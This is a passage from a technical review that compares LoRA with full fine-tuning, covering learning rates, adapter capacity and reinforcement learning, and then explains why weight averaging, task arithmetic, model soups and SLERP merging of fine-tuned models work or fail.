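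The finding about intruder dimensions concerns where LoRA's forgetting comes from, and does not imply that LoRA forgets more than full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites Shuttleworth and colleagues as further evidence that LoRA forgets less. The finding also means that two models with the same score on the target task may behave differently outside that task, although classification with one small model is a narrow basis for conclusions about current language models.

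### Learning rate, layers and batch size

Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. The team measured log loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the correct next token. They used it instead of test scores because it changes smoothly during training, which makes small differences easier to see.

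On small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and ended at the same loss. When the data exceeded what an adapter could store, LoRA's loss kept falling, but more slowly than with full fine-tuning.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. Nobody has a good explanation for this number. One derivation predicts the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and $\alpha=32$. For short runs of perhaps a hundred steps, the best factor seemed closer to 15, because a higher rate helps make up for the slow start caused by initializing $B$ at zero. An experiment that uses the same learning rate for both methods is therefore unfair to at least one of them.

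Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, even with similar numbers of parameters. Attention-only adapters of rank 256 lost to feed-forward adapters of rank 128. Thinking Machines suggests a reason based on gradients. Let $g_i$ be the gradient, over all weights, of the log-probability of token $i$. After a small training step on token $j$, the prediction for token $i$ changes in proportion to the dot product

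$$K(i,j)=g_i\cdot g_j.$$

The dot product is a sum over all the weights, so layers with more weights usually contribute more to it. Most of a Transformer's weights are in the feed-forward layers. LoRA starts learning in nearly the same way as full fine-tuning if it covers these layers, but leaving them out removes most of the sum.

LoRA also coped less well with large batches in some experiments. A batch is the group of examples that the training program processes before each update. As batches grew beyond a certain size, LoRA's loss rose more than that of full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. Thinking Machines attributes this to training a product of two matrices. Let $G$ be the gradient of the error with respect to the whole weight matrix, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning changes the matrix by $-\eta G$. A small LoRA step changes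 it by approximately

$$-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2\left(GA^\top A+BB^\top G\right).$$

The current values of $A$ and $B$ determine which parts of $G$ reach the update and how strongly. Raising the rank lets more of $G$ through, but the update is still not a simple multiple of $G$. He and colleagues compare the process to compressing the gradient and then decompressing it.

Alderete and colleagues, most of them at Fiddler AI, tested how much the learning rate can distort a comparison. They trained two models of about 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 examples. One was an encoder, which reads the whole text at once, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right as chat models do. Rank-16 adapters on all linear layers had 8.1 million parameters. Most comparisons used 15 runs per method with different random seeds. Repeated runs matter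 because, in a simulation the paper cites, experiments with one run per method missed three out of four real improvements.

The team first used conventional learning rates, $2\times10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $2\times10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts. On the encoder, full fine-tuning scored 84.6 per cent and LoRA scored 82.6. On the decoder, full fine-tuning led by 2.7 or 2.8 points, depending on how the model gave its answer.

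They then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder. Both methods did best at a quarter of their conventional rate, so the tenfold ratio between the two methods' rates held. The conventional rates had lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by 0.2. At the lower rates, LoRA scored 84.4 per cent on the test data and full fine-tuning 84.1, which was within the two-point margin the team had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent. The spread between LoRA runs also shrank to about a third of its earlier size.

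The team did not repeat the search on the decoder, but the gap there closed when the training answers included a one-sentence reason after the label. LoRA gained 4.0 points and full fine-tuning about 1.3, and both finished near 82.7 per cent. An irrelevant sentence of the same length brought no gain. Because the reason came after the label, the model could not use it to choose the label. The reason helped only by giving the model more to learn from during training.

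LoRA and full fine-tuning can score similarly on the main test but differ more on others. At the conventional rates, the encoder wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts after LoRA training and 27.1 per cent after full fine-tuning. The decoder, when it generated only a label, wrongly flagged 66.0 and 45.7 per cent. When the training data included reasons, LoRA did better, at 29.1 per cent against 34.2. An 8-billion-parameter chat model without this fine-tuning flagged at most 2.6 per cent of the same prompts, so the training data probably mattered more here than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

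### How many bits an adapter can hold

If a small adapter performs worse than full fine-tuning because it lacks capacity, it helps to measure both the adapter and the training data in bits. A model that gives a text $x$ the probability $p(x)$ can be used to compress it to about $-\log_2p(x)$ bits. As the model learns the text, the probability rises and the compressed length falls.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic facts, such as a country and its capital, and found that the models could store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. This figure is for whole networks and may not hold for an adapter, which can act only through the frozen network around it.

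Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured adapter capacity directly by training adapters on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possible tokens, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. Random tokens contain no patterns to learn, so a model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits only by memorizing some of it. If a trained model needs 104 bits for a sequence, it has stored 600. The team added sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped rising, and took that total as the adapter's capacity.

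For a small network with 2.2 million parameters, after 256,000 training steps, the results were as follows.

| What the team trained | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
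| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

These figures support both sides of the earlier debate. A rank-16 adapter uses its parameters almost as efficiently as full fine-tuning, but rank-1 and attention-only adapters store 40 to 50 per cent less information per parameter. Attention-only adapters were weaker even on random tokens, which have no grammar or meaning, so their weakness does not depend on language. This weakness was greater in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where feed-forward adapters stored 2.27 bits per parameter and attention adapters of about the same size stored 0.53.

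Adapters also take a long time to fill, so an ordinary fine-tuning run may stop long before they reach capacity. On the small network, measurements after 16,000 steps were 14 to 34 per cent below the final ones. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-1 adapter was storing 2.53 bits per parameter after 64,000 steps, and that figure was still rising.

Tan and colleagues found that an adapter's storage capacity does not come from pretraining. They attached the same rank-16 adapter to a network with random weights, and at first it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the scale of the network's output kept every token's probability below about 2 per cent, however well the adapter worked. When they added one trainable number to scale the output, capacity rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly above the 2.96 for a pretrained network with the same addition.

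Researchers disagree about how the amount of information LoRA stores per parameter changes with rank. Tan and colleagues saw it rise between rank 1 and rank 16. Engram, a company that trains customized models, reports in its article *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026) that it falls as the adapter grows. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that higher ranks store more in total, but the highest rank is not the most efficient.

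Part of the fall comes from redundant parameters. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $M$, replacing $B$ with $BM$ and $A$ with $M^{-1}A$ leaves their product unchanged, so $r^2$ of the adapter's $r(d+k)$ parameters are redundant. For a square matrix, this is half of them at full rank. At rank 16 in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it is only 0.2 per cent, so redundancy cannot explain a fall at low ranks. The design of the test may also matter. If every adapter trains on the same fixed set of facts, the larger ones can have parameters to spare, which lowers their average per parameter. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* compared ranks on fixed data, while Tan and colleagues increased the data until the adapter was full.

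Choosing a rank also requires knowing the size of the training data in bits. Engram measures how many bits the base model needs to encode the dataset, then looks for the smallest adapter that can hold them. In one of its examples, a rank-6 adapter on a single feed-forward layer stored 6.67 of the 6.75 kilobytes in a dataset. Engram says its predictions also work on real data, though the company has a commercial interest in the method. Thinking Machines uses a rougher estimate of about 1 bit per token. Both methods probably overestimate the capacity needed for useful learning, because a model can learn to answer new questions without memorizing every training answer.

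Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models for other businesses, trained adapters to write clinical notes from examples with about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 30,000 examples, ranks of 8 and above still matched full fine-tuning, but rank 4 was starting to fall behind. This is consistent with a capacity limit, although it is one company's result on one task.

### Why reinforcement learning needs so little

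Thinking Machines found that even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. The team had expected this from an argument about information. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of a training answer can teach the model something. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, called policy gradient, the model writes an answer $\tau$ and receives one reward at the end. The update is

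$$\nabla\log p(\tau)\times\text{Adv},$$

where the advantage, Adv, is how much better the reward was than expected. The first factor is the direction that would make this answer more likely. It depends only on the model and the answer it wrote, so it contains no new information about which answers earn rewards. All such information comes through the advantage. If the advantage can take $N$ different values, it carries at most $\log_2N$ bits, which is one bit if answers are simply right or wrong.

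In one of the team's experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold almost 20 times that much.

The model often learns less than this upper limit. If none of its attempts earns a reward, the advantage is always zero and the model learns nothing. The limit applies only to policy-gradient methods. A model trained to predict how its environment responds could learn more from each attempt.

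The 13-parameter experiment by Morris and colleagues goes much further, since 208 bits were enough for about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. So most of the bits in a long run of rewards must be redundant, at least when the model already has most of the ability. *Bits That Count* also distinguishes bringing out an existing ability from teaching a new one. In many of its experiments, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance when the model already had the ability.

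Tan and colleagues compared how much models memorize under supervised fine-tuning and under GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores several answers to the same question against each other. On three-digit addition, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information about its training examples as GRPO did at the same accuracy. The team also planted secret numbers in some training answers. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the model must produce a secret by chance before a reward can reinforce it. This difference matters to anyone who shares an adapter trained on private data.

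A low rank may also limit how much reinforcement learning can change a model. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* derives an upper bound on the change in a model's output probabilities that depends on the adapter's rank. The proof covers a simplified one-layer network, so it only suggests a possible mechanism for full language models.

Rank-1 adapters are already used in practice. Hugging Face's documentation for TRL, an open-source training library, includes a GRPO recipe with rank 1, $\alpha=32$ and adapters on all linear layers.

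### Do the variants of LoRA work better?

Researchers have proposed dozens of LoRA variants, most of them meant to close the gap with full fine-tuning. Four of the best known modify the scaling, the learning rates, the form of the update or the starting values.

**rsLoRA** replaces the factor $\alpha/r$ with $\alpha/\sqrt r$. Kalajdzievski (2023) proposed it because the usual factor makes the adapter's gradients shrink as the rank grows, so a higher rank may bring no benefit. With $\alpha=16$ and rank 256, the usual factor is 1/16 and the new one is 1. At any single rank, rsLoRA is ordinary LoRA with $\alpha$ multiplied by $\sqrt r$, so tuning $\alpha$ or the learning rate at each rank can have the same effect. Biderman and colleagues set $\alpha=2r$, which kept their factor at 2 for every rank, so this scaling problem cannot explain the gaps they found.

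**LoRA+** gives $A$ and $B$ different learning rates,

$$\eta_B=\lambda\eta_A,\qquad\lambda>1,$$

so that $B$ learns faster. With Adam, this has nearly the same effect as using one rate for both and starting $A$ from larger random values. For example, $\lambda=16$ corresponds to starting values four times as large, with a common rate halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Thinking Machines used one rate for both matrices and could not improve on the standard settings.

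**DoRA** separates the length of each column of the weight matrix from its direction:

$$W=m\,\frac{W_0+BA}{\lVert W_0+BA\rVert_c}.$$

The denominator divides each column by its length, and $m$ is a trainable list of new lengths, one per column. At the start, $m$ holds the original lengths and $BA$ is zero, so $W=W_0$. Training can then change a column's length without changing its direction. This requires one extra parameter per column.

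**PiSSA** changes where the adapter starts. It takes the singular value decomposition $W_0=USV^\top$ and builds the adapter from the $r$ strongest directions:

$$B_0=U_rS_r^{1/2},\qquad A_0=S_r^{1/2}V_r^\top.$$

It then freezes the remainder, $W_0-B_0A_0$. The remainder and $B_0A_0$ still sum to $W_0$, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first, but training now acts directly on the strongest parts of the matrix. The total change to the original weights is $BA-B_0A_0$, which can have rank $2r$. Adding only the trained product $BA$ to $W_0$ would therefore give the wrong model.

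Other variants raise the rank of the update without a matching rise in parameters. ReLoRA trains one adapter, folds it into the weights and starts another, so the sum of the updates can have a higher rank than any one of them. LoHa multiplies two low-rank products entry by entry, which doubles the number of parameters but allows a rank of up to $r^2$. A higher rank allows more complicated updates, but it does not by itself give the adapter more parameters to store the training data.

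Papers that introduce a LoRA variant usually report that it beats LoRA. Li and colleagues warn that such results are often hard to compare fairly, because the models, datasets and tests differ. He and colleagues therefore tested 20 published variants in one codebase. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on 22 tasks in text generation, language understanding and image classification, with three model architectures. Both LoRA and its variants were more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings, and well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

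This suggests that many of the reported gains came from comparing a tuned variant with a poorly tuned baseline. Alderete and colleagues similarly found that a better learning rate removed a two-point gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. A few variants may still help, and a variant may be worth using if it makes a good learning rate easier to find. But a user with limited time will probably gain more from trying several learning rates with ordinary LoRA than from trying several variants at their default settings.

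### When to expect equal performance

We can use the estimates in bits to check how much of the gap in Biderman and colleagues' study comes from limited storage. An adapter on every matrix in Llama-2-7B's blocks has about 2.5 million parameters per unit of rank. At 2 bits per parameter, the three adapters could hold roughly the following amounts.

| Rank | Parameters | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
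| 16 | 40 million | 80 million bits |
| 64 | 160 million | 320 million bits |
| 256 | 640 million | 1.3 billion bits |

At 1 bit per token, the 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining contain up to 20 billion bits, about 16 times what the largest adapter can hold. Full fine-tuning should therefore perform better there, and it did. In the code experiment, the results for different ranks clearly diverged after the first billion tokens, when the data already exceeded the capacity of the two smaller adapters.

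Instruction tuning on code does not fit this explanation. The dataset contains at most about 73 million bits, and the rank-64 adapter could hold more than four times as much, but it scored eight points below full fine-tuning. The adapter may have needed much longer training to use its capacity, or code may have needed changes that a rank-64 update cannot express well. The choice of metric may also matter. Thinking Machines found equal performance in log loss, but two models with almost the same log loss can differ in how many of their programs run correctly, since one wrong token can break a program.

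In supervised fine-tuning, LoRA is likely to match full fine-tuning when the adapter covers all layers, its capacity is well above the size of the data, the batches are not too large, and the learning rate has been properly tuned. In reinforcement learning with one reward per answer, adapter size rarely matters, and rank 1 can be enough. For a subject far from the pretraining data, as code was for Llama 2, LoRA may fall short even with spare capacity, so it is worth comparing several ranks on the task itself. It is also worth testing the model's other abilities in the same runs, because LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning when trained on code, but barely less when trained on mathematics.

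## Why can the weights of separately fine-tuned models be combined at all?

A network's output depends on products of weights from different layers, so it is not a linear function of the weights. Averaging two good models could therefore produce a useless one, as in the toy network whose averaged weights always gave zero. Models fine-tuned from the same base model mostly avoid this problem, and researchers only partly understand why.

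### The straight line between two models

One test is to move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss along the way. The points on the line are

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_1+t\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le1,$$

with the plain average at $t=\tfrac12$. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the mean loss of the two ends:

$$\max_t\mathcal L(\theta(t))-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal L(\theta_1)+\mathcal L(\theta_2)\big).$$

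If the barrier is about zero, the two models are linearly mode connected. (Some papers, including Song and Zheng's survey, subtract the higher of the two end losses instead, which gives a smaller barrier when one model is worse than the other.)

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, applied this test to image classifiers, using error rates instead of loss. They trained two copies of each randomly initialized network on the same images, but with different random orderings and distortions. Between the trained copies, the error rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a very small one that reads handwritten digits. Starting from identical weights therefore does not guarantee that two trained networks can be combined.

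The team then trained a single network for a while before copying it. Copies of ResNet-20, a small classifier, were linearly connected if they had shared the first 3 per cent of training. Copies of the larger ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, needed to share about 20 per cent. Having less time to drift apart after a later split did not explain the result, because it was the same when the team gave copies of two smaller networks a full-length training run after the split.

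Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share an entire pretraining run, so there should be no barrier, or drop in performance, along the straight line between their weights. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, confirmed this for networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on other photographs, drawings or chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, but clear barriers between two networks trained on the same tasks from random weights.

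Fine-tuned copies also tend to be close together, which limits how bad their average can be. If the loss curves by at most $\beta$ in any direction, then

$$\mathcal L\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal L(\theta_1)+\mathcal L(\theta_2)\big)\le\frac{\beta}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2.$$

On clip-art images, Neyshabur and colleagues measured a distance of 178 between two fine-tuned networks and 822 between two trained from scratch. For the same $\beta$, the limit is about 21 times lower for the fine-tuned pair. On chest X-rays, the distances were 200 for the fine-tuned pair and 255 for the pair trained from scratch, but the latter still had a barrier between them, so distance is probably not the whole explanation.

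### Hidden units in a different order

Another cause of barriers is that a network's hidden units, the individual numbers a layer computes, have no natural order. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of $x$. The first unit outputs $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, the second does the same for $-x$, and the network adds the two. Its input weights are $(1,-1)$ and its output weights are $(1,1)$. Swapping the units changes the input weights to $(-1,1)$ and leaves the output weights the same, and the network still computes the absolute value. But averaging the weights of the two networks gives input weights of $(0,0)$, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

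The same holds for any layer. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders a list, then replacing

$$W_\ell\to PW_\ell,\qquad b_\ell\to Pb_\ell,\qquad W_{\ell+1}\to W_{\ell+1}P^\top$$

leaves the network's output unchanged, where $b_\ell$ holds the constants that layer $\ell$ adds. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{3498}$ such reorderings for a simple network with three layers of 512 units. Two networks trained from scratch have almost no chance of ending up with the same one.

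According to Song and Zheng, pretraining gives each unit a role, and fine-tuning largely preserves these roles. This could also explain the results of Frankle and colleagues. The units of a random network have no roles yet, so the same unit can take on different roles in two copies, but after some shared training the roles are mostly settled.

Ainsworth and colleagues tried to undo the mismatch by reordering one network's units to match the other's. Their fastest method searches for the reordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together. Finding the best reordering for all layers at once is intractable, so the method optimizes one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until no further reordering brings the weights closer. It takes seconds to minutes and needs no data.

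Reordering removed the barrier completely for simple networks on handwritten digits and for very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. At the standard width, a barrier remained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, reordering cut the barrier by 67 per cent. The team also reordered and merged two networks trained on different, unbalanced parts of a dataset. The merged network had a lower loss on the combined data than either source network, but it did worse than an ensemble of the two or a network trained on all the data.

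Reordering cannot help if two networks have learned different features, and Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering connects. Reordering is also harder with more than two models. Ainsworth and colleagues align each model with the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself be a poor network, and merges models in pairs instead.

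### Model soups

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead improved accuracy by averaging the weights of several versions, and called the result a soup.

A uniform soup averages all the versions. A greedy soup starts with the version that scores best on held-out validation data and adds the others in order of their scores, keeping each only if it does not lower the soup's validation accuracy. The team fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, to classify ImageNet photographs. They also tested the versions on five altered or harder sets of images, including sketches. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

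| Method | ImageNet | Average of the five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup (5 models) | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble of all models | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy soup came close to the ensemble but took only as much compute to run as a single model. The uniform soup did slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet because it included some poor versions. Some of these had been fine-tuned with a high learning rate, and the team found barriers between such models even though they shared a base.

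With a much larger image model, the greedy soup kept 14 of 58 versions and reached 90.94 per cent on ImageNet, just above the previous record of 90.88. The single version with the best validation score reached 90.72. The soup's 0.22-point gain over that version, about 110 of the 50,000 test images, was statistically significant but small. Gains on text were also small, with the greedy soup improving BERT by at most 0.7 points on four language tasks.

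### Adding and subtracting task vectors

All the models in these soups had learned the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined models trained on different tasks. For a base model $\theta_0$ and a model $\theta_i$ fine-tuned on task $i$, the task vector is

$$\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_0,$$

and the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_i\tau_i.$$

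The user chooses the scale $\lambda$ on validation data. With $n$ models and $\lambda=1/n$, this is the plain average.

The team fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs, car models and satellite photographs. Adding two task vectors kept 98.9 per cent of the separate models' accuracy on average. The best model that combined all eight kept 91.2 per cent.

Subtracting a task vector makes a model worse at the task. For the largest CLIP model tested, it lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent, but accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent.

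Subtraction also reduced an unwanted behaviour. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments until 57 per cent of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model. Of a thousand outputs, an automatic classifier labelled 0.8 per cent toxic, compared with 4.8 per cent for the base model. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the vector's direction mattered. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments was less effective, leaving 1.8 per cent of outputs toxic and raising perplexity to 17.2.

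Task vectors can also make up for a lack of labelled data. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp examples, the team started with a task vector from a model trained on labelled Amazon reviews. They then added a vector from a model trained only to predict Yelp text and subtracted one from a model trained only to predict Amazon text. A small T5 model scored 89.9 per cent this way, compared with 88.6 when trained only on labelled Amazon reviews and 91.1 when trained on labelled Yelp reviews.

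Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles and suggest that this keeps interference low. But two random vectors with millions of entries are also nearly at right angles, so the finding is weak evidence. Two weight changes at right angles can also still affect the same output.

### Is fine-tuning approximately linear?

A common explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly around its base. For one output $f$ and input $x$, the first-order approximation is

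$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\tau^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

If this were exact, adding two task vectors would simply add their effects on the output. The first term it leaves out is

$$\tfrac12(\tau_1+\tau_2)^\top H(\tau_1+\tau_2)=\tfrac12\tau_1^\top H\tau_1+\tfrac12\tau_2^\top H\tau_2+\tau_1^\top H\tau_2,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. The last part, $\tau_1^\top H\tau_2$, appears only in the merged model, so training either source model alone could not have corrected for it. If both task vectors double in length, their linear effects double but this part quadruples. The approximation therefore holds only for small updates.

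In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested the explanation on CLIP with the same eight tasks. They added up the task vectors as usual, but applied the sum to the linear approximation of the network instead of the network itself. If fine-tuning were linear, the network and its approximation would score about the same. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

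| Model | Smaller CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Larger CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Task vectors added to the real network | 71.4 | 85.1 |
| Same task vectors added to the linear approximation | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| Linear approximation, with task vectors trained on it | 76.5 | 88.5 |

The linear approximation achieved only 38 per cent of the real network's gain for the smaller model and 52 per cent for the larger one, so linearity explains only part of why task vectors can be added together. But it does seem to reduce interference. Fine-tuning the linear approximation itself produced a merged model that beat the ordinary merge by 5.1 and 3.4 points, though it took somewhat more computation.

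Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that merging needs weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector changes the output only for inputs from its own task. Linearity would not guarantee this, because one task's vector could still change the outputs for another task's inputs. In CLIP, disentanglement held approximately near the base weights and broke down when the team scaled the task vectors beyond their original length.

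Disentanglement appears to come from pretraining. The smaller network averaged 48.5 per cent when trained separately on each task from the same random weights. Adding all eight task vectors to those weights gave 5.5 per cent, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3.

It is less clear why pretraining produces disentanglement. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that one property of a model is enough to produce both disentanglement and weight vectors at right angles to each other. The property is too hard to enforce directly, so the paper encourages right angles instead and reports that this improves merging.

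### Predicting when a merge will fail

Models fine-tuned from the same base do not always merge well. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, used five methods to merge language models fine-tuned on eight GLUE tasks. Performance on some tasks dropped sharply under every method. They found that failure correlated strongly with differences between the models' internal representations, the numbers they compute in their hidden layers, but barely with conflict between the weights, such as task vectors with opposite signs.

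Cao and colleagues also derive a limit on how well any weighted average can preserve these representations. If the representations have $d$ dimensions and lie up to $\Delta$ apart, they put the smallest achievable distortion at

$$\Delta^2\,\frac{d}{2(d+1)},$$

which approaches $\Delta^2/2$ for large $d$. This is best read as a worst case for many tasks that are all equally far apart. With only two representations, the midpoint is $\Delta/2$ from each, a squared distance of $\Delta^2/4$ in any number of dimensions.

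Some of the failures may also be less fundamental than they look. When the team averaged eight versions of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on WNLI, a test of what a pronoun refers to, fell from 78.9 to 19.7 per cent. WNLI has two possible answers, so a model that had lost the ability and was guessing would score about 50. The lower score suggests that the merged model systematically chose the wrong label or did not answer in the expected form. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) cites earlier work showing that merging can disrupt how a model follows format instructions, and other work proving that information about the tasks survives in the merged weights. It also finds that measuring interference in a model's outputs does not predict collapse either.

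*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) returns to the weights. For each weight, it measures how much the task vectors disagree by their variance, using the identity

$$\text{mean of squares}=\text{square of mean}+\text{variance}.$$

If two models change a weight by 0.02 and −0.02, the mean change is zero and the whole change counts as interference. If both change it by 0.02, there is no interference. If only one changes it, half of the change counts as interference, even though the other model may not need that weight. The calculation takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a 7-billion-parameter model.

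Variance is an imperfect predictor because it can be high even when the merged model keeps most of its accuracy. For eight task vectors of equal length at right angles, seven eighths of the total squared change counts as interference. Yet Ilharco and colleagues kept 91.2 per cent of accuracy with eight vectors that were nearly at right angles. The paper calls variance a proxy for interference.

Researchers also disagree about whether mergeability is a property of a single model or of a combination. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) compares models in pairs, and contrasts this approach with a study that scores each model by merging it with random partners. The paper also cites evidence that models merge less well if they have trained for too long on their own task. Shorter training may sacrifice little accuracy, since Ilharco and colleagues found that fine-tuning two image models for more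 than a few hundred steps did not make the merged model more accurate.

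## How do the main merging algorithms compute the merged weights?

Most merging algorithms compute each weight of the merged model from the weights at the same position in the source models. They differ in how much influence they give each source model at each position, and in whether they need data as well as the weights to decide this.

### Averages and scaled task vectors

The weighted average of $n$ source models is

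$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\theta_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The share $w_i$ of each model is the same for every weight in the network, and equal shares give the plain average.

In the general form of task arithmetic, each task vector has its own scale $\lambda_i$:

$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_i\lambda_i\tau_i=\Big(1-\sum_i\lambda_i\Big)\theta_0+\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i.$$

The second expression shows that task arithmetic is also a weighted sum of models, but one that includes the base model. If the scales add up to 1, the base model's coefficient is zero and the result is an ordinary weighted average. If they add up to more than 1, the base model's coefficient is negative.

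Suppose two models are merged with a scale of 0.8 each. If one model raised a weight by 0.02 and the other left it unchanged, the merged weight rises by 0.016, compared with 0.01 under plain averaging. If both models raised it by 0.02, the merged weight rises by 0.032, more than in either source model. Larger scales therefore dilute each model's changes less than plain averaging does, but they can overshoot where the models agree.

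Scaling each task vector separately helps when some matter more than others. Ilharco and colleagues got better accuracy in their Yelp experiment by giving the vector for classifying reviews a higher scale than the two vectors for predicting text.

To explain why adding task vectors works, *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) assumes that each layer's output in the merged model is approximately a combination of its outputs with each task vector alone.

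### Spherical interpolation (SLERP)

The average of two vectors can be shorter than either of them. For example, the average of two vectors of length 1 has length 0.71 if they are at right angles and zero if they point in opposite directions. *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) gives this shortening as the reason for using spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. Ken Shoemake introduced the method in computer graphics, according to *Structure-Preserving Invariant Interpolation Schemes for Invertible Second-Order Tensors* (2022).

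SLERP moves from one model to the other along an arc. The program first writes each model's weights as one long list, usually layer by layer, and scales both lists to length 1. It then finds the angle $\Omega$ between these unit vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and computes

$$\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,v_1+\frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,v_2,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 at the first model to 1 at the second. Equal steps in $t$ turn the vector through equal angles.

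At the midpoint, both SLERP coefficients are $1/(2\cos(\Omega/2))$, so the result is the plain average divided by $\cos(\Omega/2)$. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) shows that rescaling each point on the straight line to length 1 gives the same set of vectors as SLERP, though usually at different values of $t$.

For models fine-tuned from the same base, even the difference in length is tiny. Suppose the base weights have length 100 and two fine-tuned models have each moved by 1, at right angles to the base and to each other. The angle between the models is about 0.8 degrees, and their average is only 0.0025 per cent shorter than either one. More generally, *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that the gap between SLERP and linear interpolation shrinks with the square of the distance between the two vectors. Programs often switch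 to linear interpolation when the vectors are nearly parallel, because $\sin\Omega$ is then close to zero and dividing by it is unreliable.

*Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), which describes a widely used merging toolkit, cites SLERP's success as evidence that a spherical path between models often has a lower loss barrier than a straight one. This seems unlikely for nearly parallel models, because the two paths almost coincide, but it could be true of models that have moved much further apart.

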